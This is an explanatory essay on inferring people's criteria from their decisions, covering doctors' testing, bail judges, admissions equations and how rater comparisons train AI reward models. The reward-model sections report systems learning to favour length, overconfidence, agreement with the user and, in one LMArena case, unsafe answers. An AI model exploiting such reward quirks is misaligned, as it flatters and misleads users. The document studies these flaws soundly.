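Chest pain does indicate a higher risk of blockage, but doctors tested patients with chest pain 16 percentage points more often than other patients with the same predicted risk. More generally, they gave too much weight to symptoms, somewhat too much to demographic facts, and too little to earlier laboratory results and vital signs. Unlike the imaginary doctor, who neglected older patients, doctors at this hospital tested older patients and women slightly more than their risk warranted. They tested Hispanic patients slightly less than their risk warranted.

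Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors respond to how typical a symptom is of heart attacks. They measured this by a ratio:

share of patients with a blockage who have the symptom / share of patients without a blockage who have it

Nine symptoms, including chest pain and shortness of breath, had a ratio above 1. Dizziness and nausea had ratios below 1. An accurate doctor would also use this ratio when estimating the probability of a blockage. The proposed error is that doctors count the ratio twice, raising an already correct probability further for symptoms with a high ratio. Once Mullainathan and Obermeyer accounted for the typical symptoms, symptoms in general no longer had a clear additional effect on testing.

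Chest pain could instead stand in for something unrecorded, such as how ill the patient looked. But among patients whom doctors tested, symptoms added nothing to the full model's prediction of a blockage, which counts against this explanation. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call their evidence on doctors' psychology suggestive, and it is weaker than their evidence that doctors leave some high-risk patients untested.

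### The current charge in bail decisions

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar comparison for bail in a 2018 study of New York City judges. Their algorithm predicted what defendants would do if released, whereas the mug-shot network predicted what judges would decide. The bail algorithm used facts available at the hearing, such as the current charge and earlier convictions, but not race.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019). If the algorithm had chosen whom to jail, the city could have jailed as many people as before and had up to 24.7 percent less crime by people awaiting trial, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with the same level of crime. Both options involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so both figures depend on an estimate of how those people would have behaved.

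Judges, including strict ones, did especially badly with the riskiest defendants. Sunstein attributes much of this to what he calls current offense bias. Judges treated high-risk defendants as low-risk when the current charge was minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk when it was serious. Suppose one defendant is charged with petty theft and has missed court five times, while another is charged with serious assault and has no record. A judge who looks mainly at the charge releases the first and jails the second, although the first may be much more likely to miss court.

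Sunstein calls this a cousin of availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. The charge is the reason for the hearing, just as chest pain is the reason for the patient's visit. In both studies, people seem to give too much weight to the most prominent fact and too little to background information.

### Learning from lenient judges

Differences between decision-makers can reduce the selective-labels problem for bail, as they did for the heart tests. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 70 miss court.

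Known outcomes are enough to compare an algorithm with the strict judge. The algorithm starts with the 900 people the lenient judge released and picks 200 of them to jail, which leaves 700 free, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer than 70 of those 700 missed court, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same level of strictness. Kleinberg and colleagues used this kind of comparison as one check on their results. The comparison could overstate the algorithm's performance if the lenient judge were unusually good at spotting who would turn up, because the algorithm would then start with an easier group.

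We can also use these figures to estimate a range for how many of the people the strict judge jailed would have missed court if released. Of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants, 135 missed court, and anywhere from none to all of the 100 in jail might have done so if released. So if everyone had gone free, between 135 and 235 would have missed court. The strict judge's defendants were similar, apart from chance differences, so the same range applies to them. Since 70 of those she released missed court, between 65 and 165 of the 300 she jailed would have done so, or between 22 and 55 percent.

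*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2021) uses limits of this kind to test for mistaken beliefs. Suppose a judge has accurate beliefs and releases anyone whose chance of missing court is below some level, say 40 percent. Any group of people she releases must then miss court less than 40 percent of the time on average, and any group she jails would have missed it at least 40 percent of the time if released. Whatever level she chose, no group she releases can be more likely to miss court than a group she jails, even if she knows things about defendants that researchers can't see.

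Suppose the figures above describe defendants who had never missed a court date. At most 55 percent of those the strict judge jailed would have failed to appear. Suppose she also released some defendants of the same race who had missed several dates, and 60 percent of them failed to appear. No single level of acceptable risk can explain both decisions if her beliefs about risk are accurate, so she has either misjudged the risks or applied different standards to the two groups.

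Rambachan has to rule out different standards by assumption. For example, a researcher might allow a defendant's race to affect a judge's values while assuming that earlier missed court dates matter only as evidence of risk. Rambachan proves that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every recorded fact could affect the judge's values directly, or if the jailed defendants could have behaved in any way had they been released, any pattern of decisions would be consistent with accurate beliefs.

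Under a range of such assumptions, Rambachan found that at least 20 percent of New York judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013 about who would fail to appear. Other judges may also have made mistakes that the test could not detect. The beliefs of the judges found to be mistaken seemed to vary too little between defendants at predictably low risk and those at predictably high risk. Judges who relied heavily on the charge and neglected the rest of the record would show this pattern, but so would judges who paid too little attention to everything.

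Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume more than Rambachan did. Rambachan points out that their pooled comparison supports conclusions about judges' mistakes only if all judges have the same values, those values do not vary with the defendant's characteristics, and no judge has better private information than another. Rambachan analysed each judge separately and allowed values and information to differ between them.

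### Aims that the outcome leaves out

An outcome model can reveal mistakes only about the outcome it predicts. Judges may care about things other than missed court dates, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may serve another aim well.

Kleinberg and colleagues could test for some of these aims. If judges were trying to prevent crime and not just missed hearings, the algorithm's advantage should shrink, but the two risks are so closely related that predicting one largely predicts the other. Judges may also have been trying to avoid jailing too many Black and Hispanic defendants, but the algorithm's advantage did not depend on ignoring that aim. An algorithm that held the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail at 28.5 percent reduced crime by about as much as one without that limit. Another that kept crime at its existing level would have jailed 40.8 percent fewer Black defendants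 and 44.6 percent fewer Hispanic defendants than the judges did.

The current charge is harder to interpret. A judge may know that the petty thief with five missed court dates will probably miss a sixth, and still think it unjust to hold someone for months over a petty theft. Another may accept that the man charged with assault is unlikely to reoffend, but think the harm would be terrible if he did. Both would seem to have current offense bias. They would be going beyond the law where it allows judges to consider only flight risk, but their beliefs could be entirely accurate.

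Rambachan's method helps only partly. A researcher can allow the charge to affect the judge's values and compare only defendants with the same charge. This could still reveal misjudgments about age or earlier missed court dates, but not whether the judge gave the charge too much weight as a sign of risk. The evidence that judges rely heavily on the charge is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so because they misjudge risk.

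The heart-attack study has a similar problem. Checking for ECGs helped rule out the possibility that doctors were sparing frail patients an invasive procedure. A general wish to earn more or play safe can't explain the results either, because doctors tested some patients too much and others too little. But a doctor might fear blame more for missing a heart attack in someone with chest pain than in someone with dizziness, because colleagues and courts would find that mistake harder to excuse. She would then test too many patients with chest pain and too few with dizziness, even if she knew everyone's risk exactly. The lack of an ECG makes this less likely, since a doctor who suspected a heart attack would have little reason to withhold such a cheap test.

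Researchers could also ask about beliefs directly. Harries had doctors estimate each patient's risk separately from deciding whether to prescribe, and judges could estimate flight risk separately from deciding whether to release. Suppose the petty thief's actual risk is 60 percent. A judge who estimates it at 10 percent has made a mistake, but one who estimates it at 60 and still releases him is applying some other criterion.

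Researchers could also give judges accurate predictions and see whether their decisions change, as with Alice and Bob's cards. Many American states already supply predictions of risk at bail hearings. But McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding a recommendation to the prediction changed judges' decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. A recommendation may protect a judge from blame if a released defendant commits a crime, or she may learn from it what others consider an acceptable risk. An experiment meant to correct judges' beliefs would therefore have to give them the prediction without a recommendation.

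## What people reward when they compare AI answers

Developers train AI systems on people's comparisons of answers, so the criteria those people apply can affect everyone who uses the systems. Typically, a person sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. Records of these choices are called preference data, and they seldom include the person's reasons.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of ratings by people from many backgrounds. A user asked whether the system knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that this might have changed, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. It was more up to date but also longer, more cautious and more polite, and we can't tell from the record which of these mattered.

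### From choices to scores

Developers often use preference data to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. As Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, explain, a reward model is usually a language model whose last layer produces a single number instead of text. The standard way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

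P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives A a 73 percent chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes the training as logistic regression on score differences, and warns against reading a score as an absolute measure of quality.

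A reward model is thus a model of the decision-maker, usually fitted to many people's choices at once. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers have the AI system write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the system to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. This pushes the system towards anything that raises the score, including qualities that raters couldn't name or wouldn't defend. For instance, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five current reward models and found that biases involving length, overconfidence and agreement with the user persisted. The models also favoured or penalised answers for resembling the writing style of particular language models.

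Raters are not very consistent, either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68 percent of the time. They were less likely to repeat choices they had first marked "slightly better" than those they had marked "much better". This is a small study of one kind of answer, but it suggests that even an excellent model of a rater would often fail to predict individual choices.

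### What comparisons can reveal

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer to a question has one score, regardless of which answer it is compared with. Suppose people prefer A to B by two to one, and B to C by two to one. The model then implies that they prefer A to C by four to one, because score differences add, so the odds multiply.

Real choices may not follow this pattern. Suppose a rater chooses A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its clarity, and C over A for its brevity, each time in two out of three comparisons. If the three pairs occur equally often, the best-fitting model gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, so it shows no preference even though the rater has three criteria.

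Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that in such cases training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice rates, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The scores therefore depend on which comparisons the developers collected as well as on what the raters thought. If the answers to a question fall into two groups and nobody compares answers across the groups, the data cannot show which group is better, because adding 10 to every score in one group would fit the choices equally well.

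*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the ways in which the paired answers differ, and expressed preferences are the differences that predict which answer people choose. Raters cannot reveal a preference about a quality on which the answers never differ. If both answers to every question about marriage reflect secular values, the ratings cannot show whether raters would have preferred a traditional answer. The Plymouth doctors' cases had the same limitation, since no invented patient was over 60.

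Raters for PRISM and for a later dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start a conversation about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with a topic such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, which was told to write four answers with "diverse values". Those answers were fairly uniform in style but differed in content, for example in whether they mentioned social justice or the environment. The same group of people could have rated both datasets and appeared to care about quite different things.

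### Asking a language model for principles

One way to find expressed preferences is to ask a language model to guess them and then check the guesses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, named their method after constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles (a constitution) and a language model uses it to judge answers. The inverse method starts with the judgments and looks for the principles:

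1. Show a language model two answers and the rater's choice, and ask for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Group principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. Keep one principle from each group.
4. Have a language model apply each remaining principle to every pair, noting whether it favours the first answer, the second or neither, and compare the results with the raters' choices.
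5. Drop principles that seldom apply or are wrong more often than right, and keep the ones with the largest surplus of right over wrong.

The final check is to give a language model the finished list and count how many choices it reproduces. Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on artificial choices that followed arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. It often recovered principles close to those rules.

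Human choices are harder to use as a test, because a language model already shares many ordinary preferences. On a set of human ratings called AlpacaEval, GPT-4o predicted the choices about as well without a list of criteria as with one. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the preferred one. Without a list, GPT-4o agreed with only 27 percent of the reversed choices. With a list derived from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66 percent of the choices in new pairs. The list clearly contained information about the choices, but when the choices are ordinary, a model may predict them accurately with little help from the list.

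Findeis and colleagues also tested principles that would suggest bias on about 13,000 choices. Selecting the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57 percent of the choices on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models, and 58 percent in PRISM. Presumably few raters want an answer to be too long. They may choose longer answers because these tend to contain more detail, or because they take length as a sign of effort. Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles correlate with choices but haven't been shown to be the raters' reasons, and that different lists of principles may fit the same choices equally well.

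A list of principles also does not specify how to combine them. If one principle favours accuracy and another favours brevity, the list does not specify which answer to pick when the longer one is more accurate. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared two ways of applying the same principles. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked an answer. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods picked the same answer only 73 percent of the time. The language model matched 64.5 percent of raters' choices and the vote matched 60.7 percent, but some of the language model's advantage may have come from its own preferences rather than from the list.

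Even a single principle can be ambiguous. When two language models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72 percent of the time. One model applying the same principle twice agreed with itself about 81 percent of the time, so part of the disagreement between models comes from reading the same words differently. Clifford and colleagues then had a language model rewrite weak principles using examples where they had failed. This brought the vote's accuracy to within a point of the language model's, and the two procedures now agreed 78 percent of the time, but models still disagreed about what the principles meant nearly as often as before.

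### Learning features from the differences between answers

Movva and colleagues start their method, WIMHF, by looking for ways the answers differ, without using the raters' choices. They avoid asking a language model to guess the raters' reasons.

WIMHF first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. It then finds patterns in these differences with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained to describe each difference using only a few features from a limited set and to rebuild the original numbers from that description. WIMHF uses 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active for any one pair of answers. A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second does.

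At this stage the features are only numbers. To name one, the researchers show a language model five pairs in which the feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the answers. They collect five suggestions and test each by having another language model apply it to 300 other pairs. They keep the name that best matches the feature's values, and drop the feature if no name matches better than chance.

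Only then does the method use the raters' choices. For each feature it fits

P(the rater chooses the first answer) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Including ℓ matters because long answers often win. Without it, any feature that tends to make answers longer would get credit for the length.

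The researchers report each result as a change in win rate, which is an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has more of a feature than the other answer, minus its predicted chance when it has less. The order of the answers is random, so a change of −31 percentage points means an answer with the feature wins roughly 35 percent of the time against one without it.

### How much the features capture

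Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. They compared how well the features and a reward model trained on the same choices predicted which answers people preferred. They scored both by AUC, the measure used in the mug-shot study, on which guessing scores 0.5. On the five datasets they examined most closely, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average across those datasets, the features achieved 67 percent of the reward model's gain over chance.

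The share varied widely across datasets. It was 93 percent on LMArena (the current name of Chatbot Arena) but only 30 percent on HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. One likely reason for the low share on HH-RLHF is that WIMHF uses the answers without the question. Adding information about how the answers related to the question improved predictions noticeably on HH-RLHF but very little on average.

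The features' names are approximate. The correlation between a feature's values and a language model's judgments based on the feature's name averaged only .33, though it was presumably higher for the features the researchers kept. A feature called "refuses user's request" may therefore also respond to other things or miss some refusals. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the names as a starting point and reading the pairs behind them.

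There are also wider doubts about sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested them on 113 tasks, such as detecting from a language model's internal activity whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Adding sparse autoencoders to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement, even when training examples were scarce or mislabelled. But those tasks involve detecting a property specified in advance, while WIMHF looks for properties nobody has listed. The autoencoder did help with that. On average, a language model could reliably name 19.6 of its 32 features, compared with 4.9 for principal components, a standard statistical way of summarising many numbers. Repeating the analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model, or a different random starting point, produced features with very similar names.

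Movva and colleagues also compared their method, WIMHF, with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, using each method's top ten features for each dataset. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices when considered alongside the method's other features, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's 50 principles. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to find broad principles, such as answering the question directly and with specifics, and missed some narrower preferences with large effects. But each method found predictive features that the other missed, so a researcher could reasonably use both.

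### What raters reward on different datasets

The table gives some of the features that WIMHF found, with the change in win rate after accounting for length.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions or role play | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
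| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Answers directly with practical suggestions | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |

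Raters in most of the datasets liked direct answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some conflicted. HH-RLHF's raters favoured answers that turned down unethical requests, whereas LMArena's users voted heavily against refusals. LMArena and Reddit users also liked jokes, which HH-RLHF's raters disliked. Developers often mix several datasets in training, so the reward model may learn a compromise that suits none of the groups.

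Raters within a dataset can also disagree about a feature. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much a feature's effect varied between people. Using prose instead of lists was the least popular feature overall and the most divisive, with an estimated 18 percent of raters preferring prose. A reward model with a single score for everyone would steer the system towards lists for these people too.

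Users' votes against refusals may reflect what they had asked for. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that the refusing answer had generally been right to refuse, while the other had often produced sexual or otherwise harmful text. But LMArena's users write their own questions, so someone who has asked for an explicit story may simply be applying the criterion "does what I asked". The same person might vote for a refusal if someone else had made the request. The data don't show whether users like harmful content or dislike being refused, although the preference for sexual content remained when Movva and colleagues excluded pairs containing an explicit refusal.

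### Reversing a thousand choices

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena choices and measured it with the RewardBench 2 test questions, where guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The model was right on only 8.9 percent of the safety questions, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. The researchers then reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2 percent, and its accuracy on other skills, such as maths and following instructions, did not change detectably.

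The researchers changed only the recorded choices, so this is good evidence that those choices had made the reward model favour unsafe answers. It also shows that WIMHF can find the particular records responsible. The experiment does not show why people had voted against the refusals, and the corrected reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Reversing the votes also meant deciding that the system should not follow them, and that decision could not come from analysing the votes.

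People also use LMArena's votes to rank AI systems, with ratings like those of chess players. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings after reversing the same kind of vote, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model's rank had therefore depended partly on how often it refused requests.

### Why answers about sustainability lost

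In Community Alignment, an answer that emphasised sustainability won only about a third of the time against one that did not. Movva and colleagues think the raters were objecting to irrelevance. They doubt that the raters were hostile to environmental concerns, partly because 75 percent of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

Their examples support this. One person wanted ideas for a stylish outfit for a formal event. The winning answer suggested a black tuxedo, and the losing one recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. Another person wanted help building a first website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. The losing answers probably mentioned the environment because the dataset's creators had told the model to write answers with diverse values, so one of the four might promote sustainability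 whatever the question.

In the same dataset, answers also did worse when they emphasised community ties (by 20 points), technological solutions (19), cultural or spiritual reflections (25) or luxury (10). The raters probably didn't dislike all of these themes. It is more plausible that they wanted a practical answer to their question, and that any theme the model added for its own sake got in the way. If so, answers that emphasised sustainability did worse mostly because they tended not to answer the question.

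Irrelevance may not be the whole explanation, though. The size of the penalty differed significantly with raters' politics and country, and sustainability was among the features individual raters varied on most. If raters were responding only to irrelevance, and agreed about what was irrelevant, their politics should have made little difference. Some raters may have disliked the theme itself, or been quicker than others to consider it irrelevant. But their politics are weak evidence about this, since a person can care about the environment and still resent a lecture on it.

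Questions where sustainability is relevant would help separate these explanations. If someone asks how to cut a household's carbon emissions and raters still mark down the answer that discusses them, they are objecting to more than irrelevance. A reward model needs such examples too. If sustainability appears mainly in losing answers, the model may learn to penalise the topic even when users ask about it, although the raters never expressed that preference.

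### Are these the raters' own reasons?

Some raters in Community Alignment explained in writing why they chose an answer. Movva and colleagues used a language model to compare 5,000 of these explanations with the four features active for the same pair of answers. The explanation mentioned at least one of the four in 60.4 percent of cases, compared with 33.3 percent when they substituted four random inactive features.

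The gap shows that WIMHF picks out differences that raters notice. It is weaker evidence that those differences decided their choices, because a feature is active whenever two answers differ on it, whether or not the difference affects anyone's choice. The comparison also ignored direction, so a rater who praised an answer for its long list of options would count as a match for a feature about avoiding lists. The raters' explanations are also stated criteria, with the same weaknesses as the Plymouth doctors' ratings.

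Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) rely much more heavily on plausible explanations in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*. They gave GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, told it which answer the user had chosen, and asked for the likely reasons. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences. After grouping similar ones and dropping rare groups, they had 21 categories covering more than 89 percent of the original list. GPT-4o cited clarity most often (in 48 percent of comparisons), followed by thoroughness (39 percent) and accuracy (29 percent).

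Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the categories as a "canonical basis" of human preferences, but the 89 percent is the share of GPT-4o's phrases that fit into the categories. It doesn't measure how many choices the categories can predict. Thoroughness and conciseness are both on the list, so the categories could explain a vote for either the longer or the shorter answer. To check GPT-4o's reasons, the researchers showed some of the comparisons to 50 new people, told them which answer had won, and asked why. These people selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70 percent of the time. But they had not made the original choices, so they were looking for a plausible cause of someone else's behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson thought people do the same when they explain their own behaviour.

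The categories do reflect patterns in the data. When Vodrahalli and colleagues trained language models on the comparisons labelled "concise", the models' answers became 60 percent shorter. For nearly 40 percent of the categories, training on that category's comparisons significantly improved the intended quality.

Plausible explanations for a reward model's scores often fail a stricter test. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, asked GPT-4o why a reward model had scored one answer above another, then tested each proposed reason by rewriting the answers. For example, if the reason was a friendly tone, they made the lower-scoring answer friendlier and the higher-scoring one less friendly. If the reason was right, the first score should rise and the second should fall. Across the three reward models they studied, both changes occurred for only 35 to 38 percent of GPT-4o's reasons,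 compared with 38 to 48 percent for a language model they trained on the results of such tests. Some good reasons may have failed because the rewriting also changed something else.

Using the same method, He et al. found that one reward model tended to reward padding, more formal wording for the same content, and precise statements of uncertainty that made an answer seem better calibrated. They illustrate the more formal wording with a change from "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%".

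Zhang and colleagues make such habits easier to inspect by building a sparse autoencoder into the reward model. An answer's score is then a weighted sum of its active features, and anyone can look up or change a feature's weight. The weights show exactly how the reward model computes a score, but GPT-4o still has to name the features, and the weights may not match what mattered to the raters.

Researchers could check whether a reward model's scores match raters' judgments by testing rewritten answers on people as well. One group of raters might see an answer about reducing household emissions, and another group the same answer without its paragraph on sustainability. If the paragraph lowers the reward model's score but makes raters like the answer more, the reward model has learned a rule that its raters do not follow.

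## Whether the criteria people apply are the ones to adopt

Developers who train an AI system on a reward model adopt their raters' criteria, including any that the raters would disown. A university department could do much the same by turning the tutor's equation into its admissions rule. The argument for using captured criteria this way has three premises:

1. People really apply these criteria.
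2. They would endorse them on reflection.
3. The criteria give good results in new cases, and go on doing so when a system or an applicant tries to score as highly as possible on them.

Records alone rarely establish that the tutor applies the criteria in her equation, because the equation could predict her offers well and still give weight to school fees she never looks at. Her colleague can check the most important weights by giving her pairs of files that differ in one respect. This check is useful even if the aim is only to reproduce her offers, because a rule that uses fees will match them only while fees, marks and ability are related as they were in the old files. A new scholarship scheme at the expensive schools could change that relationship within a year.

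A person may apply a criterion she would disown, such as the tutor's fondness for her old school. Copying her policy would make things worse, because a rule would apply the preference every time. Showing her the criterion and asking whether she endorses it could reveal this, but her approval is weak evidence if she wants to defend her past offers, or if a bonus of 0.3 points out of ten looks too small to worry about. She might take the bonus more seriously if she saw a list of the applicants who lost a place because of it. People can also reject a useful criterion on reflection. A loan officer might disown her reliance on how borrowers explain a fall in cash flow because it sounds subjective, even if their explanations help to predict who repays.

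The last premise is the hardest to check in advance. Suppose teachers write longer references for applicants they admire, and the tutor's equation gives weight to length. This does little harm while nobody knows about it. Once schools find out, every reference will be long, and the rule will favour whichever school writes the most. Training an AI system against a reward model has a similar effect, even if nobody knows what the reward model favours. A department can limit the damage by leaving unusual files to people, and by having the tutor decide some of the cases that arise under the rule and refitting the equation to those decisions. This is reasonable, but it uses some of the labour the rule was supposed to save.

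### Copying a policy or revising it

The tutor's colleague could show her the equation and ask what she would change, instead of turning the captured policy into a rule. Much weaker versions of the three premises would then be enough. The equation only has to be accurate enough to start a useful conversation, and if she rejects one of its criteria, that is a reason to have the conversation.

Rorer recommended getting people out of admissions decisions as early as possible, arguing that if a committee's decisions have any validity, an equation fitted to them will almost certainly have more. He also thought that an equation would, if anything, make the selection process easier to change, though he expected critics to complain that it would freeze the process. An equation lists the variables and their weights, so people can see the policy and question it. A department that dislikes the policy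 can change a number in the equation, whereas Rorer had "no such faith" that anyone could change a policy by trying to change a committee's attitudes. Medical schools could also compare their equations, and advisers could tell applicants which schools were likely to want them.

Rorer is surely right that a numerical weight is easier to change than a habit, but he offers no evidence on whether departments would change it. A committee has to argue about real applicants every year, while a department can use an equation for a decade without reviewing it. Schools could also tailor their references to published weights.

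A weighted sum can also closely match decisions that someone made by a quite different rule, as Rorer's own simulation showed. A department that studies its equation may therefore be debating a policy it never had. This is a serious problem if the members want to understand their past decisions, but less so if they want to decide what to do next year. They can discuss whether marks should count twice as much as interviews without knowing whether marks did in the past.

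Kenneth Hammond and his colleagues built a computer program, POLICY, for discussions like this. It let people express their policies, compare them, change them and see how the changes affected their disagreements. Dhami and Mumpower report that this kind of feedback helps people reduce conflict faster.

Part of the reason may be that people misread their disagreements. In a typical experiment, two people learned to use the same cues in different ways and then judged a series of cases. For each case, they gave separate answers, agreed on a joint one, and then saw the correct answer. Their policies gradually became more alike, but they went on disagreeing because each applied the new policy less consistently than the old one. Inconsistency accounted for more of the conflict than differences in policy did.

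Two people with the same policy can seem to disagree because they apply it inconsistently. Suppose two tutors share a policy, and the equation for it correlates .8 with each tutor's ratings. If their lapses are unrelated, their ratings will correlate only .8 × .8 = .64, and each may conclude that the other has different priorities. Dhami and Mumpower call this false disagreement. Tutors with different policies can also seem to agree. If one goes entirely by marks, the other goes entirely by references, and the two cues correlate .9, they will agree about nearly every applicant, but not about one with excellent marks and a very poor reference. Charting the tutors' policies would show each pair whether their policies actually differ.

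### A model that decides who reads the files

Harvard's Department of Government used a model of its admissions committee in a more limited way. It received 600 to 700 applications a year and accepted about 7 percent. Two faculty members read every file before any weeding began. King and colleagues fitted an equation to four years of decisions. The equation estimated each applicant's chance of admission from grades, test scores and other facts that staff could enter without faculty help.

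The predictions were informative but far from perfect. Hardly anyone had a predicted chance above one half, and the committee had accepted some applicants with very low predicted chances. King and colleagues therefore refused to set a cut-off. Rorer reports that Dawes, by contrast, had found a score at Oregon below which the committee had never admitted anyone, and had proposed rejecting such applicants without discussion. Dawes estimated that graduate schools across the country would save $18 million a year by doing the same.

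At Harvard, one faculty member now read each file in the first round. An applicant went on to further readers if that person gave a high score or asked for a second opinion, or if the predicted chance was high. The model could therefore get an applicant more attention but could not reject anyone by itself.

The new procedure still favoured the kind of applicant the committee already liked. Suppose an unusual applicant appeals to half of the faculty. The chance that at least one reader likes the file is 75 percent with two readers but only 50 percent with one. The model won't make up for the missing reader, because unusual applicants tend to have low predicted chances. The button helps if readers use it. Later models would then be fitted to decisions that include even fewer unusual successes. King and colleagues believed that the new procedure lost "very little, if any, information" and considerably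 reduced the committee's work, but they did not run the old and new procedures side by side.

The committee, which King chaired at the time, accepted the model in the sense that it adopted the procedure. The article doesn't report that anyone asked members whether the equation described their criteria, and they could easily have welcomed a lighter workload without having a view on whether it did.

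### The Denver police bullets

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets, which they thought too often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. He said it flattened on impact, so it would stop people more effectively, penetrate less and be less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which caused worse injuries. Public hearings followed, and both sides found ballistics experts to support them.

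Hammond and Leonard Adelman thought the dispute had stalled because everyone was arguing for or against particular bullets. A preference for one bullet combines a view of what a police bullet should do with a belief about what that bullet does. So officials were making claims about ballistics that they were not qualified to make, and ballistics experts were in effect making policy.

If Hammond and Adelman had simply modelled people's choices among the bullets, they would have had the same difficulty as anyone who tries to tell goals from errors by watching behaviour. Someone who opposed the hollow-point bullet might have cared more about injuries than the police did, or might just have believed that it caused more of them. The two researchers therefore asked different people about each part, in three steps:

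1. They found out from policy makers which effects of a bullet mattered. There were three: how well it stops someone from returning fire, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders.
2. They had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each of these, without asking which bullet the city should buy.
3. They combined the experts' ratings with weights for the three effects, giving each effect equal weight.

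The table uses invented ratings from 0 to 100 to show how the last step works. A higher rating is always better, so a bullet that rarely causes serious injury gets a high rating for limiting injury.

| Bullet | Stops return fire | Limits injury | Spares bystanders | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 40 | 50 | 50 | 46.7 | 42.0 |
| A | 80 | 20 | 25 | 41.7 | 68.5 |
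| B | 60 | 65 | 70 | 65.0 | 61.5 |

The choice between A and B depends on values, so no ballistics expert can settle it. But B has better ratings than the current bullet on all three effects, so it ranks higher however those effects are weighted.

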